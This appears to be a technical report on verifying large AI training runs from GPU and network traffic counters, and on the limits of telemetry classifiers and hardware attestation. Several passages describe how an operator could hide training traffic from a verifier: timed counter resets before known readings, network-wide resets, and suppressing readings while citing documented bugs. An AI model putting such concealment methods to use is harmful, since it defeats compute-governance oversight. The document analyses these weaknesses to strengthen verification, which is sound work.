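Suppose each step takes ten seconds and the network cards exchange gradients in one burst at full speed. The burst lasts 0.69 seconds. Real software often spreads the exchange out by overlapping it with computation, but Avesani and colleagues describe training traffic as bursts that can approach link speed, separated by quieter periods.

If the burst starts 4.7 seconds into the step, a program that polls every second gets these readings.

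| Time in the step | Cumulative 64-bit counter | Average rate over the last second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 15.0 GB | 15.0 GB/s |
| 6 seconds | 34.5 GB | 19.5 GB/s |
| 7 seconds | 34.5 GB | 0 |

When all the readings are available, both columns give a total of 34.5 gigabytes. Neither shows that the port ran at 50 gigabytes per second, because each interval includes idle time. The utilisation percentage in NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters*, which divides the increase in the data count by the link's capacity, has the same limitation. It would be 69% for a second that contained the whole burst, but 6.9% for the full step.

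A 32-bit counter is too small even at this pace. If a program reset InfiniBand's basic counter after each reading, the counter could record at most 17.2 gigabytes per second, so it would miss half of a burst that fell within one interval. A 32-bit byte counter on an Ethernet port would wrap eight times during such a burst. If we ignore headers, the program would measure an increase of only 93 megabytes and miss 99.7% of the traffic.

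### Missed polls

Suppose the program misses the poll at six seconds. The cumulative counter still reads 34.5 gigabytes at seven seconds, so the total is preserved, but the timing of the traffic is less precise. A record of one-second rates, however, loses 19.5 gigabytes, more than half of the step's traffic. If the program fills the gap by repeating the previous rate, it calculates 30 gigabytes, which is 13% too low. The data fields in NVIDIA's UFM telemetry would have the same problem, because each also covers only one sample period.

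Infrequent polling can make the error far worse. If a program saves only one one-second rate in thirty, and each step takes exactly ten seconds, every saved reading comes from the same point in the step. The total is zero if the readings all miss the burst, or ten times too high if they all contain it. Real steps vary slightly in length, so the readings would gradually shift to different points in the step, but the total could still be badly wrong over a short period. According to NVIDIA, the diagnostic tool ibdiagnet compares two samples taken one second apart by default. In this job, about five out of six such checks would find no gradient traffic.

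A missed poll doesn't have to mean lost data, even when the program reads a rate. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVML calculates its GPM averages from continuously running counters, so each average includes every burst between its two samples. After a missed poll, the program can compare the next sample with the last one it kept and multiply the average by the longer interval to get the total. The samples have to be at least 100 milliseconds apart.

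In one of their tests, a workload ran for 46 seconds while nvidia-smi took a reading every 90 seconds. The older PCIe readings never rose above 1, while the GPM readings for the same connection reached 13 and 22. But nvidia-smi displayed the GPM values one interval late. A verifier polling every 90 seconds would therefore attribute traffic from the ten-second steps to steps nine places too late.

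DCGM's profiling rates can also have deliberate gaps. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes a command that pauses collection so that an engineer can use another tool. Until someone resumes collection, DCGM returns blank values to every program that reads the rates through the same host engine. A ten-minute pause would leave out 60 steps, or 36 terabytes of NVLink traffic per GPU. A blank is easier to recognise as a gap than a zero. The NVLink 5 byte totals should keep rising during the pause, because NVIDIA lists them separately from the profiling fields.

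### An unnoticed reset

Suppose a verifier reads a card's 64-bit counter only at the start of the run, when it is at zero, and at the end. With no reset, the final reading is 3.4 petabytes. If the counter resets after 10,000 steps, the final reading is 3.1 petabytes, which looks normal but omits a tenth of the run's traffic. If it resets after 60,000 steps, the final reading is 1.4 petabytes, and the verifier would conclude that the run had only 40,000 steps.

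Daily readings limit how much traffic an accidental reset can erase from the count. The card sends about 298 terabytes per day, so the counter reaches about 1,790 terabytes by the end of the sixth day. If the counter then resets at step 60,000, late on the seventh day, the next reading is only about 17 terabytes and the reset is obvious. The verifier still loses the count of the 281 terabytes sent between the sixth reading and the reset, which is 8% of the run's total. With readings every second, the loss would be at most one burst of 34.5 gigabytes.

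An operator who knows when the readings take place can hide much more traffic. The operator resets the counter 1.6 hours before the first daily reading, 3.2 hours before the second, 4.8 hours before the third, and so on. The readings are 20 terabytes, then 40, then 60. They never fall, and each day's difference is a plausible 20 terabytes. After 11 days the verifier has counted 220 terabytes, but the card has sent nearly 3,300.

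The trick works because the calculated total can't exceed the final reading as long as no reading is lower than the one before it. Readings every second would force the operator to reset the counter during almost every burst, and readings at unpredictable times would make a lower reading much more likely.

Comparing the card's counters with those of the switch port at the other end of its cable may not help either, because one command could reset both. NVIDIA documents an ibdiagnet option, `--pc`, that resets the basic and extended counters across the whole InfiniBand network.

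### The error from headers

Headers cause a smaller and more predictable error. In the earlier examples, each InfiniBand packet had 24 extra bytes and each RoCE packet had 62. Parav Pandit's change to the Linux kernel's RDMA code lists the main header sizes behind these figures. Traffic between separate InfiniBand networks needs an additional 40-byte routing header. Some packets carry further headers, which the estimates below ignore.

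An InfiniBand packet can carry at most 4,096 bytes of data, according to O'Reilly's *Packet Addressing Basics*, so each card sends at least 8.4 million packets per step.

| Network | Data per packet | Extra bytes per packet | Excess in the count | Excess over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | 4,096 bytes | 24 | 0.6% | 20 TB |
| InfiniBand with the extra routing header | 4,096 bytes | 64 | 1.6% | 54 TB |
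| RoCE | 4,096 bytes | 62 | 1.5% | 52 TB |
| RoCE | 1,024 bytes | 62 | 6.1% | 209 TB |

The last row applies to an Ethernet network with the usual limit of 1,500 bytes per packet. Pandit's code sets aside 96 bytes for the largest possible combination of headers, then chooses the largest standard data size that fits, 1,024 bytes. An operator needs a limit of at least 4,192 bytes to send the full 4,096 bytes of data per packet.

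Even if the verifier doesn't use the packet count to correct for headers, a 1.5% excess would make a 100,000-step run look like 101,500 steps, which is a much smaller error than confusing ordinary all-reduce with ZeRO-3.

Avesani and colleagues note that NVLink's overhead is harder to estimate because the design is proprietary. An engineer can instead measure it on GPUs that support both the RAW and DATA throughput fields. If the job's 601 gigabytes per step came with 5% overhead, the RAW count would rise by about 30 gigabytes more than the DATA count, nearly as much as the network card sends in a step.

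## Accuracy tests and fault reports

The calculations above assume that each counter records what its definition describes. An engineer can check this by reading the counter before and after sending a known number of bytes through the port. No one appears to have published a full test of this kind, with the measured error, for NVLink, InfiniBand or RoCE, but a few published tests cover part of it.

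### Tests with a known volume

For NVLink, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) copied blocks of chosen sizes between two V100 GPUs (*NVBleed*). A user on NVIDIA's developer forum read the counters of a DGX A100, a server with eight A100 GPUs, before and after running two programs (*How to measure the performance of NVLINK while I running HPL*). For RoCE, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent large, known volumes of data to an NVIDIA network card (*A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout*).

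| Test | Hardware | Volume sent | Volume counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | V100, NVLink 2 | Single copies, from a few bytes to several 256-byte packets | Rises in steps of 32 bytes | No figure |
| DGX A100, bandwidth test | A100, NVLink 3 | Not stated | 911,452 KiB on link 0, each way | Unknown |
| DGX A100, Linpack benchmark | A100, NVLink 3 | Not stated | 0 | Unknown |
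| Dong and colleagues | Custom board to a ConnectX-6 Dx card, RoCE | 16.4 TB, three times | Port counters not reported | Unknown |
| InfiniBand | No public test | – | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues wanted to work out NVLink 2's undocumented packet format. They read the receiving GPU's counter through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, so they didn't test NVML or DCGM. The counter would record a one-byte copy as 32 bytes, but this rounding is negligible for a transfer of gigabytes. The bigger limitation is that they assumed the counter was accurate, because they inferred the packet format from it. Their test wouldn't have shown a 1% undercount on a long transfer.

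They also found that two counters on the same link can differ by a whole job's traffic. They rendered five frames in Blender, a 3D graphics program, over a link that another program was using to copy data continuously. The "total" counters included Blender's traffic, but the "user" counters didn't. A verifier whose monitoring program read the "user" counters could miss a training run.

In the DGX A100 thread, the bandwidth test raised the count on each of the three links the user listed by the same amount, to within 1 KiB. This suggests that the counters are consistent, but their accuracy can't be judged without knowing the volume sent. More oddly, GPU 0's listed counts didn't change at all between readings taken before and after Linpack ran on all eight GPUs for about ten seconds. Perhaps the benchmark moved its data by another route, such as PCIe and the server's main memory. No one answered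 the user's question. A verifier relying on NVLink counts alone might have concluded that the GPUs weren't working together.

In another forum thread, *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*, one reply allows a better consistency check because it lists the counts for all 12 links on each of four A100s. The transmit and receive totals should match, since whatever one GPU sends, another receives. The transmit counts add up to about 2.38 billion KiB, and the receive counts to only 8 KiB more, a gap of about three parts in a billion. This check would probably reveal a counter that missed traffic on one GPU, but not counters that all missed the same share.

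Dong and colleagues came closest to a proper test for RoCE. Their sender was an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, on a board built for a particle physics experiment. Each transfer moved 16.4 TB in about an hour, using about 16 billion packets, of which the network lost four or five. Each block of data carried a sequence number and checksums, so the receiving software could tell whether everything had arrived. The only missing step was reading the network card's port counters. With 62 extra bytes per packet, `rx_bytes_phy` should have risen by about 17.4 TB for each transfer, summed over the two ports that the receiving server had combined.

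With a loss rate this low, lost packets could explain a gap of a few kilobytes between the counts at the two ends of a cable, but not a gap of a gigabyte. Retransmission can have a larger effect when the receiver is slow. In a 40 GB test that wrote to a storage device, the sender resent 7,508 packets, which would have added roughly 0.08% to its port count.

The usual check for InfiniBand is much weaker than any of these. UCX-Py's *Monitoring Transports*, a guide for users of a Python communication library, recommends watching `port_xmit_data`, which "should dramatically increase" when traffic flows, but a counter that missed half the bytes would still pass this check. A better test would be to send 100 GB in full-size packets and check that the counter rises by about 25.1 billion.

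### Validations of other readings

Researchers have tested other GPU counters more rigorously. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) describes tests on an H20, a Hopper-generation GPU, with programs that kept its processors busy for different, known numbers of clock cycles. The counters had a median error of 0.0% and a maximum of 0.2%. An earlier step compared tens of thousands of values with the results of NVIDIA's own software, and all matched exactly. But both sets of results came from the same stored counter data, so the match only confirmed the arithmetic. Comparing DCGM with NVML would have the same weakness if both read the same register.

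Wassermann and colleagues found larger errors when they checked NVML's GPM readings on an H100 against Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler. Two measures of GPU activity were off by an average of 28.35 and 8.74 percentage points. Correcting for changes in clock speed reduced the errors to 2.31 and 0.95 points. NVLink rates count bytes instead of clock cycles, so they probably don't have this problem, but the tests couldn't confirm that because each program ran on a single GPU.

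NVIDIA has a tool, dcgmproftester, for testing DCGM's profiling fields. NVIDIA's release notes mention the tool's self-validation mode but give no error figures for NVLink.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely Ethernet counters agree in ordinary use on a large operator's wide-area network, which connects distant sites. Over five-minute windows, the counts at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% for 95% of links. Traffic into and out of the same router agreed to within 0.21% for 95% of routers.

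Timing probably explains most of the 4% gap, since the clocks at the two ends are only loosely synchronised and packets take time to arrive. If one reading included an extra 12 seconds of steady traffic, the gap would be 4% over five minutes but only 0.014% over a day. A verifier comparing the two ends of a cable should therefore use long intervals, because short ones would require a tolerance that an operator could exploit.

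Everyone who ran these tests wanted accurate counts and controlled the software that reported them. A test that found no errors would therefore show only that a counter is accurate when the operator cooperates. An operator could later install a different driver, which might misreport the counts.

### Counters that stopped

Red Hat's notice about InfiniBand reports that data and packet counts, in both directions, stop at 4,294,967,295 when read with the perfquery tool on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 and 7 with mlx4 or mlx5 cards. The hardware is almost certainly working correctly, because the InfiniBand standard requires 32-bit counters to stop at their maximum value. Later Linux kernels and `perfquery -x` avoid the problem on devices with 64-bit counters. Red Hat's own solution is available only to subscribers.

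Some of a port's counters can reach their maximum while others keep rising. In *IB Network measurement*, a post on Oracle's forum, User_QH55X (2020) gave three readings from a switch port between two Oracle systems. Both data counts stood at 4,294,967,295 each time, while the number of packets sent rose from 105,223,800 to 105,356,726 in ten seconds. The user asked whether the data count had reached its maximum, and nobody replied.

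The data counter had almost certainly filled up. It fills much sooner than the packet counter because a full-size packet adds 1,030 to the data count but only 1 to the packet count. The kernel's 2015 change wouldn't have helped, because it affected the files for a server's own ports, and this user's tool was querying a switch.

The packet count puts limits on the missing total. If nobody had reset the counters separately, the port had sent at least 17.2 GB and at most about 434 GB, the amount if every packet was full-size. This range is wide, but it is better than treating 17.2 GB as the total.

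A stuck counter is harder to notice on a chart of changes over time, which is how IBM's monitoring tool ZIMon shows InfiniBand counters. In *RDMA data from Zimon*, Agar (2018) read the tool's source code and found that it looks for a 64-bit file first, then falls back to `port_xmit_data`. On a server with only 32-bit counters, the change would drop to zero once the counter was full, and a busy port would look idle.

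Software can also report a counter's maximum value when the counter never reached it. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a memory-error count of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest 64-bit number. Dell attributes it to a miscalculation that a driver update fixes. A program can get this number by subtracting one from zero in a variable that can't hold negative values. If it appeared in a traffic count, a verifier might mistake it for a saturated counter.

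### Queries that returned nothing useful

The A100 user's NVLink query failed because the user typed `0` after the nvidia-smi option `-gt`, which takes `d` for data alone or `r` for data plus protocol overhead. The error message did not identify the mistake, but the corrected command worked. The owner of two Quadro RTX 5000 cards got the same message from the same argument in *NVLINK lists both graphics card as Link*, and wondered whether the link was working. Older drivers need a different option, `-g`, so an inspector's script could fail on one server and succeed on the next even if both counters were working.

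The successful reply used the `d` option, but nvidia-smi labelled the results "Raw", its name for data plus overhead. In the DGX A100 thread, the same option produced the label "Data", so someone reading a saved log couldn't be sure whether the figures included overhead.

Some missing or zero readings are correct. In *Nsys does not display NVLINK counters on GH200*, a user couldn't see NVLink readings in an NVIDIA profiler, even after trying a newer version. The person investigating first suspected a display fault, then noticed that the system had only one GPU. In *Problems with lts__t_requests_srcunit_tex_aperture_peer*, a counter for reads from another GPU's memory stayed at zero while the NVLink counts showed data moving, because that counter covers GPUs connected by PCIe.

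DCGM has had real faults as well. NVIDIA's release notes, which run to version 3.3.7, include these:

| Reading | Hardware | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling fields sometimes N/A | H100 | DCGM deleted samples before using them | Version 3.1.8 |
| Profiling fields sometimes N/A | H100 divided into separate instances | Not stated | Version 3.2.3 |
| All fields wrong after a few hours | GPUs divided into separate instances | Not stated | Version 3.1.3 |
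| Fields may fall to 0 after a time | V100 with two or more active sessions | Not stated | None listed |

The profiling fields include the NVLink rates. A false zero or a wrong value is worse than N/A, because it looks like a measurement. NVIDIA warned in older notes that PCIe bandwidth could be wrong when DCGM alternated between groups of measurements. UFM, the InfiniBand management software, had a related fault in version 4.18.0. NVIDIA said that UFM's main telemetry wasn't "being updated properly" and fixed the fault in a later release. If a cumulative reading isn't updated, the port appears to have sent nothing.

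Some gaps in the readings are permanent and harmless. NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink* explains that the NVLink 5 byte totals return N/A on older GPUs, so N/A is normal on an H100 but needs an explanation on a Blackwell GPU. It also warns that DCGM's error report can leave out blank values, so a missing row isn't necessarily a zero. A user reported missing NVLink bandwidth in April 2024 in NVIDIA's *Issues*, the public list of problems with the DCGM Exporter, and the entry is labelled as a bug.

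These reports show that the failures happen, but not how often. People post on forums when something goes wrong, and NVIDIA's notes don't list how many GPUs each fault affects.

### Faults and concealment

A GPU's readings can also disappear when it fails. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examined incidents at a German computing centre in which a GPU had "fallen off the bus", meaning the server could no longer communicate with it. Of seven such incidents between January 2025 and February 2026, five had complete records. In all five, some or all of the GPU's readings vanished, with little or no warning in its temperature or power use.

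The researchers dated each incident from the moment when the number of readings dropped, so the disappearance is partly a result of their method. Their account of the monitoring software is more useful to a verifier. When one GPU's readings disappear, the exporter can keep returning normal readings for the others, so the server still looks healthy to someone monitoring it remotely. Readings also tend to disappear when something is happening to the GPU, rather than at random.

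An operator who wanted to hide traffic could produce the same record by telling the exporter to leave out a GPU. If a verifier monitors 10,000 GPUs and faults interrupt each one's readings for an average of an hour per month, about 14 GPUs would be missing from the record at any moment. A verifier who treated every gap as a violation would therefore constantly accuse an honest operator. But if the verifier accepted every gap, the operator could switch off the readings whenever a forbidden job was running.

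The pattern of gaps in the data can partly help a verifier tell faults from concealment. Hardware usually fails one GPU at a time, so it wouldn't explain 512 GPUs ceasing to report together for 11 days. A software bug could, and a dishonest operator could find a believable excuse in NVIDIA's list of known issues. For example, an operator running DCGM 3.1.7 on H100s can blame intermittent N/A readings on a documented fault. The verifier could remove that excuse by requiring version 3.1.8 or later.

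Records other than telemetry can also support the operator's account. At the German centre, a health check tries to list each server's GPUs every 30 minutes, and the scheduler takes a server out of service if the check fails. But the operator keeps those records too. A false zero can even mislead the operator's own systems. Krentsel and colleagues describe a router bug that sent duplicate messages, one of which gave the number of packets received as zero. The control software classified working connections as broken and stopped using them.

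A gap in the readings of a cumulative counter leaves traffic uncounted only if the counter also resets during the gap. But a GPU that has fallen off the bus usually needs a reset or a reboot before it works again, which probably zeroes its NVLink counts. An accidental failure and deliberate concealment would then both leave a gap in the readings followed by a count that starts near zero.

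## Experiments that infer the workload from GPU telemetry

A verifier mostly wants to know what the GPUs were doing, and must interpret even complete and accurate readings to find out. Several research groups have tried to infer the workload from such readings. The main experiment on detecting training relies on power, memory and processor activity, and uses only a little traffic data.

### Training detected from one reading per second

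*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that labels a GPU as training or not training. It uses nine NVML readings, taken once per second: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which the GPU sends and receives data over PCIe. None of these readings contains any part of the model or its training data.

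The researchers ran roughly 150 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, with at most eight GPUs in one server. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (a finished model producing answers) and 185 were other work, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised the training in 421 of the runs. The average run lasted under three minutes.

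Their software cuts each run into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly the power pattern repeats. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labels each window by vote. Changes over time matter because a single snapshot can make inference look like training. In a separate test, 101 of 286 inference set-ups performed about as many calculations per byte of memory traffic as training does.

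The method works because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Both run a forward pass through the model, but training also runs a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

### The 98.2% figure

The paper's main accuracy figure is 98.21% ± 0.84%, over 26,496 windows. The researchers divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so no run appeared in both the training and the test data.

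The 98.2% mostly measures how well the classifier recognises workloads it was trained on, because different runs of the same workload could appear in both the training and test sets, and there were about nine runs per workload. When the researchers left out one undisguised workload at a time, an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on the missing workload, which is a better guide to what a verifier could expect from a cooperative operator.

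The paper presents 98.2% as a result for undisguised workloads, but the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. The classifier averaged 95.2% on kinds of disguise missing from its training data, or 92.2% when attackers who knew how it worked are included. It scored below 50% in the hardest case. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) mistakenly quotes 98.2% as the result for disguises missing from the training data.

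The classifier also did well on unfamiliar hardware. Trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. This is higher than the headline figure, probably because the test left out the disguised runs. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs.

### How much the interconnect data contributed

The only interconnect data among the nine readings came from PCIe, with no counts of NVLink or network bytes. The software calculates 13 basic statistics for each reading, so the two PCIe readings supply 26 of the 166 features, and their total supplies at least one more. The number of features doesn't measure how heavily the classifier relied on PCIe data, and Rahman and Tajdari give no accuracy figure for a version without it.

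The paper says that the classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of a common method for training large models. The classifier had no NVLink readings, so it could have done this only indirectly, for example from changes in power draw while GPUs waited for data. Elsewhere, the paper mentions NVLink throughput as something a future monitor could add.

PCIe readings can give some information about network traffic, because data moving from a GPU to a separate network card usually crosses PCIe. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports PCIe and network traffic for two jobs on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs used to develop language models. The rates below are from the busiest server in each job and combine traffic in both directions.

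| | 64-server job | 32-server job |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 512 | 256 |
| Busiest network port | 22.6 GB/s | 18.9 GB/s |
| PCIe, average per GPU | 74.5 GB/s | 17.4 GB/s |
| NVLink, average per GPU | 502 GB/s | 114.5 GB/s |

In the smaller job, six network ports ran at about 18.9 GB/s and two at about 8 GB/s. The PCIe readings split the same way, with six GPUs at about 20.3 GB/s and two at about 8.5 GB/s, so a verifier could have roughly estimated the network traffic from PCIe. But in the larger job, PCIe carried more than three times as much traffic as the network, and the same inference would have failed. Rahman and Tajdari couldn't have used this relationship in their tests, because each job ran on a single server.

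### What traffic counts reveal

Traffic should be a good clue to training, because training traffic is very repetitive. *TopoOpt* (2022) examined hundreds of training jobs at Meta, most of them spread over 32 to 700 workers. Within each job, the pattern of traffic between servers was the same in every step.

Alibaba Cloud uses this regularity to find network faults in its customers' training jobs, whose software it can't inspect. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company infers a job's structure from the throughput of each RDMA network card, measured once per second. Cards that do the same work in different copies of the model have traffic bursts with the same rhythm, so the software groups cards by the frequencies in their traffic.

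Suppose a customer uses 512 GPUs, each with its own card, and the software finds 64 groups of eight matching cards. The job then has eight copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs. If the software has also split the model's layers into stages, the order of the bursts shows which stage comes first. (Liu and colleagues also report a figure of 98.2%, but theirs is the share of the system's fault alarms that were correct.)

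Zhang and colleagues tested whether one user of a server could identify another user's program from the NVLink connection they shared. The 18 programs tested were eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. The researchers used two kinds of evidence, delays in the observer's own transfers and NVLink byte counts. The table gives their best F1 scores, which are lowered by both misses and false identifications and reach 100% when there are none.

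| GPUs running the program | GPU model | Delays alone | Delays and byte counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P100 | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 2 | V100 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | P100 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 4 | V100 | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | P100 | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| 8 | V100 | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Adding the byte counts usually improved the results, by up to 12 percentage points, but there is no score for the counts alone. Delays can be enough for a simpler task. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) used them to distinguish four molecular simulations on a pair of V100s.

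Zhang and colleagues also identified which of 50 cartoon characters another user was rendering, with an F1 score of 91.6%. When they slowed the sampling to once per second, the score was still above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing.

The researchers also divided a server between two virtual machines and could still identify the character with an F1 score of 88.6%. The byte count on a link between the virtual machines changed with rendering traffic that never crossed that link, so a verifier who took the count literally would have assigned some traffic to the wrong link.

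These NVLink tests used GPUs from 2016 and 2017, and the classifiers had been trained on every program they had to identify. All ten neural networks were being trained, so the tests don't show whether traffic counts can separate training from inference. Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (*Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, 2023) found that traffic readings from ordinary network cards separated types of job at a Spanish supercomputing centre better than the other readings they tested, such as processor use. Their method grouped similar jobs without labelled examples.

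### Recognising training and measuring its size

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier indicates only whether a GPU is training, but rules such as the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations depend on the size of the training run. To estimate that size, a verifier also needs to know which GPUs worked on the same run, for how long and how fast.

In a training benchmark, Konishi and colleagues' H100s each performed roughly 800 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 1,600 GPUs would take about 90 days to reach the EU threshold. The classifier would produce the same labels if those GPUs were instead running 200 separate eight-GPU jobs. A verifier could add up the GPU-hours labelled as training and assume top speed to set a rough upper limit on all the training in a cluster, though not on any one run.

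Errors also accumulate in such a total. The classifier mislabelled about 3.1% of non-training windows as training. If the same rate applied to 10,000 GPUs that ran only inference for 90 days, the false labels would add up to about 27,500 GPU-days, nearly a fifth of the EU threshold.

Port counters could help distinguish 200 separate jobs from a single large run, because only the large run would exchange gradients between servers, and it would do so at every step. Liu and colleagues' method helps partly, by revealing how a job divides its GPUs. However, the software needs the job's total number of GPUs to form the groups. Alibaba Cloud knows that number because the customer requested the GPUs, but a verifier would have to establish it independently.

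The amount of traffic is a poor measure of a job's size. Konishi and colleagues' larger job had twice as many GPUs as the smaller one. If every server in each job had carried as much traffic as that job's busiest server, the larger job would have had nearly nine times as much NVLink traffic in total, but less than three times as much network traffic. The switches' byte counts were no better for estimating a job's size, because they combined traffic from every job on the same part of the network.

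The experiments therefore suggest that GPU telemetry can be used to recognise training, at least for familiar workloads on one server. They give only partial evidence that it can be used to work out a job's structure. None of them estimated the total computation of an unknown run.

### Readings that an operator can't forge

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the NVML readings are genuine. To justify that assumption, they write, a working system would need three protections besides the classifier:

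1. A tamper-resistant way to read NVML's values, for example through a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or through firmware that the device verifies when it starts.
2. An authenticated channel to the verifier, with readings signed by a key held in the hardware, a fresh random number in each exchange and limits on the reporting rate.
3. Verified monitoring software, so that the operator can't substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

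The third protection is needed only if the classifier runs on the operator's equipment. A verifier could run it elsewhere, but the operator would then have to hand over the raw readings, which may reveal more than a yes-or-no answer.

An outsider can measure power draw without NVML. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a smart plug on one desktop computer. In undisguised workloads, the power at the plug rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that NVML reported.

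Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU instead of using NVML. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also uses current measurements from an H200. However, the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site.

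In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a verifier sends the GPU a task over the network, checks the answer and times the reply, so it needs neither the operator's readings nor a site visit. Three of the tests use calculations that take longer when the GPU is busy: solving a hash puzzle, doing a chain of calculations that must be done in order, and multiplying large matrices. On a T4 GPU, for example, the hash puzzle took longer when run alongside a 7-billion-parameter language model than alongside a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

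The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that reads the data in a scattered order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the reads must cross PCIe and the reply is late. In 550 measurements, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside the data, so part of the data spilled into main memory, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

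The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed other work, but it would leave an honest operator only about a quarter of an H100's memory, which is typically 80 GB. It would suit a GPU that the operator has declared idle better than one in service. Monfared and colleagues didn't calculate how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss a hidden job. The language models they ran alongside the tests were all doing inference, so a slow reply is evidence that the GPU is busy, but not that it is training.

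## A deployed fleet service: what it collects and what its attestation signs

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since 2026, sends NVLink readings out of the operator's data centre. On newer GPUs, it also checks the firmware using signatures from a key held in the chip. This provides part of what Rahman and Tajdari ask for, but the GPU signs only a description of its firmware and configuration. The traffic readings are sent separately, without the GPU's signature.

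### What leaves the data centre

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service, and said that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. NVIDIA offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. It has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what the agent collects.

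NVIDIA's list of the collected data includes these traffic readings for each GPU:

| Reading | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it |
|---|---|
| NVLink "bandwidth counters", total over all links | To see how heavily jobs use NVLink, and whether they use the connections as intended |
| NVLink bytes sent and received | To find imbalances and hotspots in traffic between GPUs |
| PCIe bytes sent and received | To find bottlenecks and check that the connections have enough capacity |

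The list has no byte counts for InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA (2026) mentions InfiniBand and "network usage" in its summary of what the agent monitors, so the agent watches both kinds of network in some way, but perhaps it checks only whether the ports are healthy. Without byte counts, the readings in the earlier training example would leave out the 34.5 gigabytes that each network card sends per step, which is the best evidence that 64 servers are working on one model.

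The agent also sends data that would help a verifier interpret the traffic readings, including the time of each server's last boot and the energy each GPU has used since its driver was last loaded. If the energy total falls, the driver has restarted, and the traffic counts may have reset too.

By default, the agent sends its readings every minute, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The NVLink byte readings probably come from DCGM's one-second profiling rates, so one reading per minute would miss 59 of every 60 seconds.

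An honest operator could easily send even less data. NVIDIA's example configuration turns off the profiling component, which would probably remove the NVLink byte readings. It also changes the sending interval to two minutes but leaves the "lookback window", the period each transmission covers, at its default of one minute. Unless the agent adjusts the window itself, half of the remaining readings would never leave the server. The operator can also turn off all metrics, turn off attestation separately, or withdraw the server from the service with one command.

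Sending readings off site helps a verifier in one way, because an operator presumably can't change a reading after it reaches NVIDIA. If the verifier had access to NVIDIA's copy, an operator who learned of an inspection on Friday couldn't rewrite Monday's figures. But the operator could have altered them on Monday, before the agent sent them.

### How the attestation works

The check follows these steps:

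1. The service supplies a random number, which the agent passes to the GPU through NVML and the driver.
2. The GPU collects measurements of its firmware and configuration. A measurement is typically a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the random number with a key held on the chip. On the H100, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each GPU's fuses, which nobody can rewrite.
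4. The agent sends this signed evidence and the GPU's certificate to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
5. NRAS confirms that the certificate comes from NVIDIA and that the signature and random number are correct. It then compares the measurements with reference values for known firmware, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements.
6. NRAS returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the customer's dashboard.

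The agent repeats this every 24 hours by default, and the operator can shorten the interval to as little as five minutes or request a check at any time. The GPU's restrictions on firmware make the long default interval less of a weakness. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents changes to it between resets. To change the firmware between two checks, an operator would have to reset the GPU, and could then load only another NVIDIA version.

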